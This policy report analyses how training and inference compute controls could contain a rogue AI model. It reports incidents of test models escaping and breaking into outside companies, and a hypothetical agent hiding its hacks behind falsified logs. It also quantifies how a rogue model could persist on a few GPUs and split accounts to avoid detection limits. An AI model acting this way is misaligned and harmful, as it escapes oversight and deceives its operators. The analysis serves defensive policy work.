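# Controls on training compute and on inference compute against a rogue AI model that already exists

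## Training a model, running it, and what changes once it exists

An AI model is a computer program whose behavior depends mostly on a very long list of numbers, called weights, and only slightly on rules that a programmer wrote. Each weight sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple processing units. In training, the developer finds the weights by repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring the error and adjusting the weights a little. Inference is running the finished model on an input to compute an output. Both need computing power, called "compute", which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary steps of arithmetic that a chip performs. Developers measure the compute used in a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second.

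According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the most compute-intensive part of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Most of these chips are GPUs, which were originally designed for computer graphics. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish the file, making the model open-weight. Others keep it on servers they own or rent and sell access through an API, an interface that lets customers send inputs and receive outputs without holding the weights.

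Running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips at a time than training it. Training pushes billions or trillions of examples through the network, so a developer who wants to finish within months must split the work over thousands of chips operating in step. A running copy needs only enough chips to hold the weights in memory and process the task at hand, which *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts at perhaps a few dozen. The paper also reports that most of the world's AI compute goes to inference, because popular models run in a great many copies. It cites estimates of 80 to 90 percent from the chip designer Nvidia and 90 percent from Amazon's cloud business. A rogue copy would therefore need only a small part of the hardware already set up for inference.

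Newer systems reach better answers by computing for longer when they are used. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that this sometimes takes an amount of compute comparable to a small training run. A model cut back to a few dozen chips would still run, but it would get less done and might do the hardest tasks worse.

### What counts as a rogue model

In this report, a rogue model is one that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and that they can no longer reliably stop. Researchers call a model misaligned when it tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what people intend. A misaligned model that its operator can still shut down at any moment is defective and possibly dangerous, but not yet rogue.

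Published definitions of "loss of control", the usual name for the wider situation, vary in strictness. Bengio and colleagues use the term only when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, applies it whenever human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results. The looser definition is the useful one for designing compute controls, because it includes cases where control could still be regained.

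A rogue model poses a different problem from misuse or ordinary malfunction. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, distinguishes them by ownership. In cases of misuse and system failure, there is an owner whom authorities can order to act. They can arrest a fraudster who writes his letters with a chatbot, and the operator of a chatbot that gives customers false information wants it fixed and can take it offline. With a rogue model, an order to the responsible party may achieve nothing, because that party has already lost the means to carry it out.

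The line between misuse and a rogue model is blurry. Bengio and colleagues point out that a person might deliberately direct a system to undermine human control. A thief running stolen weights is misusing the model until he, too, can no longer stop it. In all these cases, a company renting out GPUs would probably see the same thing at first, an account with paid bills and a hidden purpose.

Two episodes from 2026 are borderline cases of a rogue model. Models under test at OpenAI exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages*. Anthropic then reviewed its own security tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies. In those tests, a third-party vendor had left open an internet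 connection that should not have existed. The models in both episodes acted without authorization, but a developer can stop a model under test by ending the test once someone notices. Anthropic's incidents went back to April, and it did not notice them until the review.

### Where it could run, and who could switch it off

A rogue model is simplest to stop on the developer's own servers. The developer can end the process, revoke the model's credentials or disconnect the machines, and if the developer rents from a large cloud company, that company can do so too. This is still harder than pulling a plug because, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out, strong systems run across many computers at once. OpenAI aims to have shutdown procedures that work without human action in severe cases. Sastry and colleagues warn that, without good security,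 a model deployed inside the company may have easier access to private code and data, including its own weights.

Once a copy of the weights is on rented machines elsewhere, the developer can no longer shut it down, but the customer who rents the machines and the compute provider that owns them can. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a mid-sized firm licenses a developer's closed weights, tunes them for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data center, a building where many firms keep or lease machines. The license limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no operational control over the agent or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations while giving the firm falsified logs. Both the firm and the data center's operator could stop the agent, but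 the firm does not know that it should, and the operator has a paying tenant with a verified billing relationship and cannot see what the tenant's software is doing.

An agent that already works inside a legitimate customer's cloud account does not have to pass the identity checks needed to open one. Bengio and colleagues, whose material ends in December 2025, reported that models could not reliably pass those checks, but this finding is less reassuring when an agent already has access to an account.

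A model could also run on machines without their owners' knowledge. Sastry and colleagues are not very worried about hacked chips, because an owner who detects intruders, for instance by monitoring energy and compute use, can easily expel them. This holds for a single intrusion on a well-run cluster, but it is much less reassuring if a model spreads through networks like a computer worm, a possibility they also raise. Many owners would then have to notice and act, and the model could keep running on the machines of any who didn't. Colgan and colleagues write that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself on other hardware faster than anyone can detect it and order a shutdown.

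Hardware bought for the model is the hardest case. An accomplice, a front company or a deceived contractor has to take delivery of the chips and plug them in. Whoever holds a chip can generally keep everyone else from using it, and here the holder is working for the model, knowingly or not. The seller can refuse the sale before delivery, but after that outsiders have only slower means, such as a court order, a seizure, or pressure on the firms that supply electricity and network connections.

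In a fifth arrangement, the weights never leave the provider, and only an agent runs out of control. The agent is a loop of software on some ordinary computer that sends requests to a model through an API and acts on the replies. The loop needs almost no hardware and could run anywhere, but every step of reasoning takes place on the provider's chips, so the provider can stop the agent by closing the account or withdrawing the model. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes an unrelated dispute in June 2026, in which the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreigners from using the two models it had released most recently. The company had no practical way to check the nationality of so many users, so the order effectively shut the models down for everyone. An agent hiding among millions of accounts would be similarly hard to cut off without cutting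 off everyone else. Closing one account also does not stop the agent from using a second account or another company's model.

### Why policy settled on compute

Data, algorithms and trained weights are information, and anyone can copy information at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects. Sastry and 18 co-authors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and other institutions, built the standard case for regulating compute on that contrast in February 2024, when the United States had already restricted chip exports and tied a reporting duty to training compute. They named four properties:

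- Detectability: large AI facilities need thousands of chips, heavy cooling and a great deal of power, so they are hard to hide.
- Excludability: a chip's holder can keep others from using it, and a chip busy with one job is unavailable for another.
- Quantifiability: regulators can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections.
- Concentration of supply: very few firms can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them.

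The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* repeats this argument almost point for point, then describes a reporting scheme that would at first cover only large training runs.

That narrowing was there from the start. Sastry and colleagues discussed both large-scale training and large-scale deployment, and they expected regulators to be able to reach much of the compute behind both. But they argued that rules on deployment alone would be inadequate, partly because individual copies need little compute and are extremely difficult to find. They conceded that compute governance is less effective against small deployments, especially when the weights are readily available. They also recommended leaving small-scale compute unregulated to protect privacy. That exemption is a sensible limit on training rules, but it also covers the machines on which a single copy of a rogue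 model might fit.

Detectability declines most in the move from training to inference. Sastry and colleagues cite a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. At the same rate per chip, 32 chips draw about 40 kilowatts, which is too little to identify from a satellite image or a utility bill. Finding the building also doesn't show which models run inside it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), software that classifies workloads can currently tell training from inference, but finding a rogue model requires telling its inference from everybody else's. Larger operations are somewhat easier to detect, because a model running thousands of copies needs many chips, and compute records can still help to show who controls the largest inference capacity.

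Excludability weakens least once a model exists, because disconnecting a chip works the same way whatever the chip is computing. The hard part is knowing which chip to disconnect and reaching someone willing to do it. The range of usable hardware also widens after training, since developers can compress large models to run on machines that could never have trained them. Ansari lists consumer hardware among the places where controls that depend on commercial providers lose effectiveness. Sastry and colleagues expected that devices such as smartphones would remain unable to run the most powerful models. That is plausible, but it helps less if a smaller model is dangerous enough.

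Chips are as easy to count when they run a finished model as when they train one, and providers already meter customers' use for billing. But the amount of compute used is no longer a good proxy for danger. The total for a training run roughly indicates what the model can do, whereas inference has no natural end and its total mostly reflects how much the model has been used. For example, a popular translation service may use thousands of times more compute than an agent breaking into a hospital's computer network.

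The supply of advanced chips is concentrated whatever buyers use them for. According to the UN board, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. A government with influence over that supply chain can affect who receives new chips, and perhaps what security features they carry. It has much less influence over the chips already installed around the world, which are the ones a model that exists today would run on.

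Because deployment controls are weak, Sastry and colleagues focused on the training run, where the hardware is conspicuous and the developer identifiable. Once a rogue model exists, training rules would apply to it again only if it, or someone acting for it, tried to train a large successor. Smaller adjustments can change a model's behavior after training, and they use too little compute to attract attention. The test for every existing or proposed control is therefore whether it still binds when no further training is needed.

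## Checking what training rules still do after training

Some laws set a training-compute threshold, measured in FLOP, and put extra duties on the developer of any model whose training exceeded it. The EU set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. California set its threshold at 10^26, as did the US government in an order it has since revoked. Once a rogue model is running, the exact threshold matters less than what the law requires of the developer after training, and whether it requires anything of anyone else.

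### Duties that outlast the training run

The EU's AI Act goes furthest. Under the text in force since July 27, 2026, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as a model with systemic risk. The Commission, the EU's executive body, can also decide to put a model in that class whatever its training compute, and it can amend the threshold.

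The duties fall on the "provider", the Act's term for whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding but show how the Commission will enforce the law. Under them, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts. The provider must also keep assessing and reducing systemic risks throughout the model's lifecycle, which runs from the start of the main training run through release and use. Ansari's description of current rules as falling on the developer when the training run is complete is therefore too narrow for the EU.

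Providers must also report serious incidents, which the European Commission says include "(self-)exfiltration of model parameters." That term includes both a thief copying out the weights and a model copying out its own, so the EU rules cover the start of a rogue-model incident. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, officials may then request that the provider restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

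A withdrawal order would work well on a model that customers reach only through the developer's API, but it would do little about weights that someone has already copied. The order goes to the provider of the model. That does not include companies that rent out GPUs, although the industry calls them providers too. Article 93 gives the Commission no power over the machines that run such a copy.

Any law about products may miss internal use, since a developer may run its strongest model in-house for months before selling it. The EU has narrowed this gap. Its guidelines treat a model as on the market once its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service, or that affect people's rights in the EU. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a question-and-answer document, the exemption for purely internal use does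 not cover models with systemic risk.

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* dates to September 29, 2025, applies to training rather than to sale. The law defines a frontier developer as an entity that "trained or initiated the training" of a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties.

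After training, those duties consist mostly of reports. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. *California SB 53*, from the bill tracker PolicyRisk, lists loss of control and deceptive techniques among the incidents covered. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. Those summaries concern the servers where a rogue model would probably run first. But a developer can only report what it has noticed, and Anthropic took months to notice that its models had broken into outside companies during tests. AGORA's summary of the law mentions civil penalties but no power like the Commission's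 to have a model withdrawn.

President Trump revoked the American federal rule, Executive Order 14110, on his first day in office. The order, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The reports had to include the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes a second trigger, for data centers with a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 FLOP per second. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), no known model had crossed the 10^26 threshold three weeks before the order was revoked, while about 20 appeared to have crossed the EU's threshold.

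New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 are also threshold laws. The effect of any such law on an existing model depends largely on how it defines the developer and whether its definition of the developer's model includes copies and slightly changed versions.

### Three things that can happen to a finished model

Suppose a developer has trained a model well above every threshold. Someone else then copies the weights and runs them unchanged, or fine-tunes them (trains them a little further on new data) with 10^22 FLOP. Or someone uses far more inference compute on each task without changing the weights.

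| Rule | Copied and run unchanged by someone else | Fine-tuned by someone else with 10^22 FLOP | Run with much more inference per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (10^25) | No model-provider duties for the person running the copy. The original provider must keep assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. | No provider duties for the fine-tuner. The original provider's duties continue. | No new duty for anyone. The original provider's continuing risk assessment should take heavier use into account. |
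| Executive Order 14110 (10^26, revoked) | None today. The order placed its reporting duty on developers. | None today. The order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. | None today. The order did not count inference. |
| California SB 53 (10^26) | None for the person running the copy, who trained nothing. The developer must report critical safety incidents. | Probably none for the fine-tuner. The developer must report critical safety incidents. | No new duty for anyone. A large developer must still assess catastrophic risk from its own internal use. |

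The person who now has the model does not clearly take on a new duty in any of the nine cells. The duties that still apply belong to the original developer, who may no longer know where the copy is. If the model copied itself, there may be no one else the law can bind.

The EU rules have two exceptions for unchanged copies. A company that builds the model into its own AI system and sells that system must meet the Act's separate requirements for systems. If the original developer clearly excluded the EU market, a company that brings the model there inside its own product becomes the provider. Both exceptions apply to businesses that sell openly, so neither covers someone who quietly runs a copy on rented machines.

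The European Commission treats someone who fine-tunes a model as a new provider if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the original training compute. If they can't know or estimate the original figure, the threshold for models with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP. Even for a model trained with only 10^25 FLOP, a 10^22 FLOP fine-tune uses 0.1% of the original compute, less than 1/300 of the threshold. Under the guidelines, the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indicator. The Commission expects few people to qualify as new providers, and its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to avoid treating most fine-tuners as providers.

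There is a good reason to exempt small modifications, since no regulator could follow them all. Pistillo and Villalobos note that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 percent of the original compute, and that Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. But they also cite a training method that drastically improved a model's performance on practical tasks with only 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute. A modification using 10^22 FLOP just reaches that range for a model at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. For a model above 10^26 FLOP, it is less than 0.01 percent of the original compute, so a gain of that size is less likely. Even so, someone who wants to make a model less obedient may not need to make it more capable at all.

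California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered copies of a covered model. Its definition of "covered model derivative" included unmodified copies and copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A legislature can therefore bring copies under a threshold law by changing a definition, but officials would still have to find the copy and whoever controls it.

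### Getting the same ability with less training

In the third case, critics of thresholds see a more basic problem, which is that inference compute can stand in for training compute. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argues this in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). A model can reason at length before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best one. Ord cites work suggesting that ten times more inference often improves performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training, the main stage of training on large amounts of data. His rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference is worth about a fivefold increase in pre-training (0.7 orders of magnitude).

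His example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, below every threshold in the table. Someone runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, which is four tenfold increases. Each is equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude more training compute, or 2.8 in total, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, above every threshold. At the pessimistic end of the range he cites, it would still perform like a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

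Pistillo and Villalobos give a more cautious estimate. For most abilities, they estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can replace about 100 times more training compute, after which the gains level off. That would put Ord's model at about 10^26 rather than 10^27, but even 10^26 is ten times the EU threshold. They estimate larger gains for mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more inference can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training. Breaking into computer systems may also be among the skills that gain most because, as in coding, an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked. Ord agrees that many techniques reach a plateau, but he observes that developers are quickly raising it.

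Substituting inference compute for training compute reduces how much a rogue model can do with the same chips. If it needs 100 times as much inference per task, it can do only a hundredth as many tasks. A model that gets under the threshold this way depends more on computing capacity once it is running, so controls on that capacity would limit it more.

Heavier inference is one of four ways in which Pistillo and Villalobos think a developer could stay below a threshold without giving up much capability:

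- Fine-tuning: the developer keeps training a model that sits below the threshold, in a separate step that the law may not count. From published scaling data they calculate that about 15 percent more compute is enough for a measurable general improvement.
- Model reuse: the developer trains a new model with help from an older one. In the best-known version, distillation, a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's outputs, which can cut the compute needed by up to about ten times.
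- Model expansion: the developer adds untrained parts to a trained model and continues from there, saving 20 to 76 percent of the compute.
- Inference: the developer trains less and spends more compute on each request.

The European Commission's guidelines, issued five months later, settled several of these points. Fine-tuning by the provider counts toward the total, as does the compute behind any older weights built into a new model. Compute used to generate non-public training data for a student model also counts toward the student's total, but compute used to train its teacher does not. Inference for users doesn't count either. Pistillo and Villalobos had warned that a developer could keep a large teacher in-house and sell only the smaller student. The Commission partly addresses this by treating further development by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle, but this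 helps less when someone else does the distilling.

Sara Hooker objects to using compute thresholds at all. In Ansari's summary, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and that thresholds don't account for what people do with a model after training.

Defenders of thresholds concede much of this. Pistillo and Villalobos call them an imperfect but easy way to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and the Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy". On this view, officials use the threshold only as a first filter to find the few developers to examine, and evaluations then establish what the models can do. Caputo adds that rules on large training runs put the burden on a handful of rich companies instead of millions of users. He also doubts that the threshold will remain just a first filter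 in the EU, because without a clear number officials would have to decide which of a great many models to evaluate.

The first-filter reply answers Hooker well on the question of which developers to supervise. It doesn't help with a copy that is already loose, because the filter sorts models by how they were made, not by who is running them now. Counting inference as well wouldn't easily fix this. Ord points out that current thresholds are meant to separate dangerous models from harmless ones, while a threshold that included inference would depend on how each person uses the model, so the same weights could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

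### What the rules still achieve against an existing model

Training rules ensure that somebody in government knows who made a large model if it came from a law-abiding company. EU providers must keep technical documentation on the model's architecture, training process and computational resources, and hand it over on request. The European Commission applies this to open-weight models too if they carry systemic risk. In an emergency, responders could use the model's size to estimate how much memory a copy needs, and so which machines could run it. They could also ask the developer's staff, who are likely to know best how the model behaves and how to recognize it.

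The EU rules also require "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on, partly to prevent theft. This is probably the most valuable of the continuing duties, because it applies while only one party holds the weights. Once a copy is outside that party's control, better security can protect the other copies and the next model, but it can't protect against the copy that is already outside.

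A third possible benefit is that the rules might stop a rogue model from training a larger successor, though most of this obstacle comes from the amount of computation required rather than from the law. A single copy of a large model might plausibly run on 32 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, the 32 chips would need about 25 years to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 250 years to reach 10^26, but they could finish the 10^22 FLOP of fine-tuning in nine days. With or without a legal threshold, a rogue model with a few dozen chips could therefore change itself but not train a frontier-scale successor from scratch.

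The law would matter more for a training run that used thousands of chips, but the EU and California thresholds rely on developers to report themselves, and neither a rogue model nor an accomplice has a reason to do that. The EU's duties also apply only to a provider who puts the model on the market, and a successor built for private use might never have one. California's definition is better on this point because it covers anyone who starts the training, but the state still relies on that person to report it.

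An outsider, most likely the data center's owner, could notice a large training run more reliably. The data-center trigger in Executive Order 14110 came closer than the other rules to relying on such an outsider, but it would have missed a facility with a tenth of the reportable capacity. Such a facility could reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month, again at 40 percent of peak speed.

A successor may also need much less compute than its predecessor. With the tenfold saving that Pistillo and Villalobos give for model reuse, matching a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would take about 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Distillation usually produces a smaller model rather than a better one, but in one experiment they cite, a student that learned from several specialized teachers outperformed an agent trained from scratch by 42 percent. The experiment used reinforcement learning, where a program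 learns by trial and error, and the result may not carry over to general-purpose models.

Ord describes a loop that could go further. A model thinks for a long time about many problems, its developer trains a new version to reach the same answers quickly, and the process starts again from the better version. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. Every game of Go ends with a clear winner, and it is uncertain how well the loop works on tasks without such a clear result. A lawful provider in the EU would have to add up the compute from every round, but a rogue model could ignore that requirement as easily as any other reporting duty.

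Training rules restrain a misaligned model most when it has no need to hide. Suppose it still works inside the company that built it and writes some of the code for training the next model. The training run is legal and far above the compute threshold, and the company reports it. In the EU, the company must assess the risks of the new model, and in California it must assess the risks of using the existing model internally. Both duties give people a reason to check who or what has been shaping the run, but it can go ahead unless they find something wrong.

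## Estimating how much capacity a control must deny

The minimum hardware a rogue model could run on depends on its size. Developers of the strongest closed models rarely publish their models' sizes, so estimates have to use an open-weight model instead, and Mistral Large 4 is a convenient choice. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the French developer Mistral published the model's weights on October 29, 2026.

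The model has about 1 trillion parameters, or weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many specialized parts. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, roughly three-quarters of an English word. The model uses about 50 billion of its parameters for each token.

### One machine, in numbers

Memory determines the minimum hardware needed to run a model. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, a trillion parameters take up about 1 terabyte, and all of them must be in memory because different tokens use different parts of the network. Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*, a guide to running the model on one's own hardware, puts the 8-bit file at 1.1 terabytes and the memory needed at 1.2 terabytes, which leaves some room for the text the model is working on.

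Sixteen Nvidia H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each can hold that much, as can eight of the newer B200s with about 180 gigabytes each. SGLang's *Kimi K2*, a setup guide for another model with 1 trillion parameters, requires eight GPUs with at least 140 gigabytes each. A copy at 8 bits therefore needs 8 to 16 data-center GPUs, which is one or two servers. Mistral trained its model on 3,800 chips, according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, and specifies only four to run a version compressed to 4 bits.

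The amount of arithmetic follows from the active parameters. Each one takes about 2 FLOP per token, a multiplication and an addition, so a token costs about 10^11 FLOP. Suppose that a machine has eight GPUs, that each can perform 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak, and that the machine achieves 20 percent of this peak in practice:

- Working speed: 8 × 10^15 × 0.2 = 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP per second
- Output: 1.6 × 10^15 ÷ 10^11 = 16,000 tokens per second
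- Total over a year of about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds: 5 × 10^22 FLOP

At that rate, 200 such machines would have to run for a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for training. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in a year would take 2,000 machines. A single machine would stay far below both thresholds even if they counted inference.

Changing the assumptions doesn't change this conclusion much. At 5 percent use, 10^25 FLOP would take 800 machines a year, and at 40 percent it would take 100. GPUs 2.5 times as fast would cut the original figure to 80 machines. The model's size doesn't affect the number of machines, because a machine's yearly total depends only on its chips and how busy they are. A larger model produces fewer tokens from the same computation and needs more memory. A copy of a model ten times the size of Mistral Large 4 would need at least 80 GPUs, and 80 GPUs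 would still take 20 years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

Smaller and compressed models lower every figure. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) describes a heavily compressed Mistral Large 4 running on one Apple desktop computer at about 15 tokens per second. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists a model less than a third the size of Mistral Large 4 that outscored the preview version of Large 4 on a general index.

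### Checking the estimate against measured speeds

The 20 percent figure is the least certain assumption. We can check it against published measurements, because multiplying a GPU's tokens per second by 2 FLOP for each of the model's active parameters gives the FLOP per second the GPU achieved.

LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test on 128 H200 GPUs in which the machines generating output produced 24,000 tokens per second for every eight GPUs. vLLM, a project that develops model-serving software, reported in December 2025 that a cluster of H200s had sustained 2,200 tokens per second per GPU on a DeepSeek model, up from about 1,500 in earlier tests. LMSYS (2026) reported 2,633 tokens per second per GPU for the much larger Kimi K3. The last column of the table converts each result to the equivalent rate for an eight-GPU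 machine running a model with 50 billion active parameters.

| Measurement | Active parameters | Tokens per second per GPU | Share of a 10^15 peak | Equivalent for the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, earlier tests | 37 billion | 1,500 | 11% | 8,900 |
| vLLM, December 2025 | 37 billion | 2,200 | 16% | 13,000 |
| LMSYS, July 2025 | 32 billion | 3,000 | 19% | 15,400 |
| LMSYS, July 2026 | 104 billion | 2,633 | 55% | 44,000 |

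The three results on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 fit the estimate of 16,000 tokens per second fairly well. The Kimi K3 result is much higher, probably because newer chips have a peak well above 10^15.

A rogue model on a single machine would probably do worse than this, first because large clusters use their chips more efficiently. To write the next token, a GPU must load the relevant weights from its memory, and SemiAnalysis explains that this loading limits the speed when each GPU holds many parts of the network. Spreading the parts over more GPUs lets a GPU serve more requests each time it loads weights, but it requires very fast connections between the GPUs, which machines rented in different places don't have.

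The second reason is that agents process long inputs. LMSYS tested inputs of 2,000 tokens and outputs of 100. At those lengths, the machines that read inputs could have supported only about 11,000 output tokens per second across the whole cluster, while the machines that write outputs could produce 288,000, so the headline figure is the speed of the writing phase alone. LMSYS cites average inputs of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens for agents, but had not yet tested inputs that long. An agent can keep most of its input in memory between steps instead of processing it again, but then fewer agents fit on a machine.

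So 16,000 tokens per second is realistic for a large, well-run operation and optimistic for a machine on its own. A slower machine does less work, so it falls even further below any FLOP threshold.

### Three scales of operation

In forecasts, "millions of copies" usually means millions of agents working at the same time, not millions of sets of weights, each on its own hardware. Many agents can share one machine because its copy of the weights can serve them all in turn. An agent that writes 50 tokens per second and reads about twice as many uses roughly 160 tokens per second, so a machine that handles 16,000 tokens per second could serve about 100 agents. Long inputs could reduce that number severalfold.

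*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) gives a rental price of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s, or $2.50 to $4 each. At $3 per GPU, an eight-GPU machine costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year. The table uses a power draw of 1.25 kilowatts per chip before cooling, which is implied by Sastry and colleagues' figure for a large H100 cluster.

| Scale | GPUs | Power | Rent per year | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
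|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence: 5 agents, each on its own machine | 40 | 50 kilowatts | $1 million | 4,000 years |
| Operation: 5,000 agents, 100 to a machine | 400 | 500 kilowatts | $11 million | 4 years |
| Large organization: 1 million agents, 100 to a machine | 80,000 | 100 megawatts | $2.1 billion | 1 week |

These figures are accurate to within a factor of a few at best. Each additional million agents requires 80,000 GPUs, and anyone renting that many would negotiate the price.

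At the persistence scale, the model pays mostly for idle hardware. One agent uses about 0.2 percent of a machine's peak speed, but the machine must hold all the weights in memory whether it runs one agent or a hundred. The table assumes five machines so that the model keeps running if someone shuts down four of them. Running on a single machine would take 8 GPUs and $24 an hour.

Running 5,000 agents takes only ten times as many GPUs as running five, because the agents share machines. The rent comes to about $2,100 per agent per year. As a rough check, Lautier gives Mistral's own API prices as $0.70 per million tokens read and $2.10 per million written. At those prices, the same agent would cost about $5,700 a year, before any charge for resending earlier text. The rented machine costs about $0.42 per million tokens if it is always busy, so the API prices are plausible for a company that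 has idle hours and wants a profit.

The estimate for a large organization is consistent with one that Ord quotes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expects the chips used to train a frontier model to be able to run "millions" of copies afterwards. The hardware needed rises in proportion to the amount of inference per task. If every task took 100 times as many tokens, keeping all 5,000 agents working at the original pace would require 40,000 GPUs instead of 400.

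### Which scales a threshold could notice

A threshold could count the FLOP that a customer has used so far or the number of GPUs that the customer rents at one time. Counting FLOP works badly for inference. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the operation would attract attention after four years, and the five agents never would. Lowering the limit to 10^23 FLOP would reveal the operation in about two weeks, but the five agents could still run for 40 years before reaching it.

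Counting a customer's GPUs works faster, because the provider knows the number from the first day. The limit would have to be much lower than Executive Order 14110's threshold for data centers, which was 10^20 FLOP per second. That equals 100,000 of the GPUs in the example, so even a million agents in one building would have been slightly below it.

A limit of 1,000 GPUs per customer would catch the large organization unless it split its rentals among at least 80 accounts. The operation would be under that limit with a single account. A limit of 100 GPUs would catch the operation if it rented everything together, but it could avoid the limit by using five accounts with 80 GPUs each. Splitting is easier for inference than for training, as Ord points out, because the machines don't need to be in the same place. Agents on different machines can coordinate through short messages, while the chips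 in a training run must constantly exchange large amounts of data. A GPU limit is therefore only useful against an operation if someone can tell which accounts belong together, including accounts at different companies.

The limit would have to be eight GPUs or fewer to detect a single machine. That limit would cover many ordinary companies and university groups, and the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 would still fit on four GPUs. The amount of capacity rented can therefore reveal a large organization and sometimes an operation, but five agents look like any other small customer.

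Most customers above any such limit would be harmless, so the number of GPUs only gives the provider a reason to ask.

### Denying survival and denying growth

Controls on compute alone cannot realistically prevent a rogue model from surviving. They would have to keep it off every suitable group of eight GPUs in the world, including those in private hands, for as long as a copy of the weights exists. The weights can be stored without any compute. A file of 1.1 terabytes fits on an ordinary portable drive, and an accomplice could load it again years later.

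Denying growth means keeping the number of agents below some level, for example by stopping five from becoming 5,000. A control can do this even if it fails completely to deny survival.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI can reliably copy itself. The argument is strong for survival, since the model can start again from one missed machine, but weaker for growth, which depends on how quickly the model gains and loses machines. Suppose a model adds 20 percent to its machines each week and providers shut down 10 percent. The total grows by 10 percent a week and doubles in about seven weeks. If providers shut down 25 percent instead, the total shrinks by 5 percent a week and halves in about three months. Providers can therefore reverse the growth without finding every machine, as long as they keep shutting machines down faster than the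 model can replace them.

Growth also gives checks more chances to expose a rogue model. Suppose that each new account independently has a one in ten chance of being exposed. A model that opens five accounts then has a 59 percent chance of avoiding exposure, while one that opens 50 has a 0.5 percent chance. This matters most if one exposed account leads investigators to the others. If the provider only refuses the suspicious account and tells no one, the model loses little and can try again elsewhere. A rogue model may also learn which kinds of account get through, which would make its chances better than calculated here.

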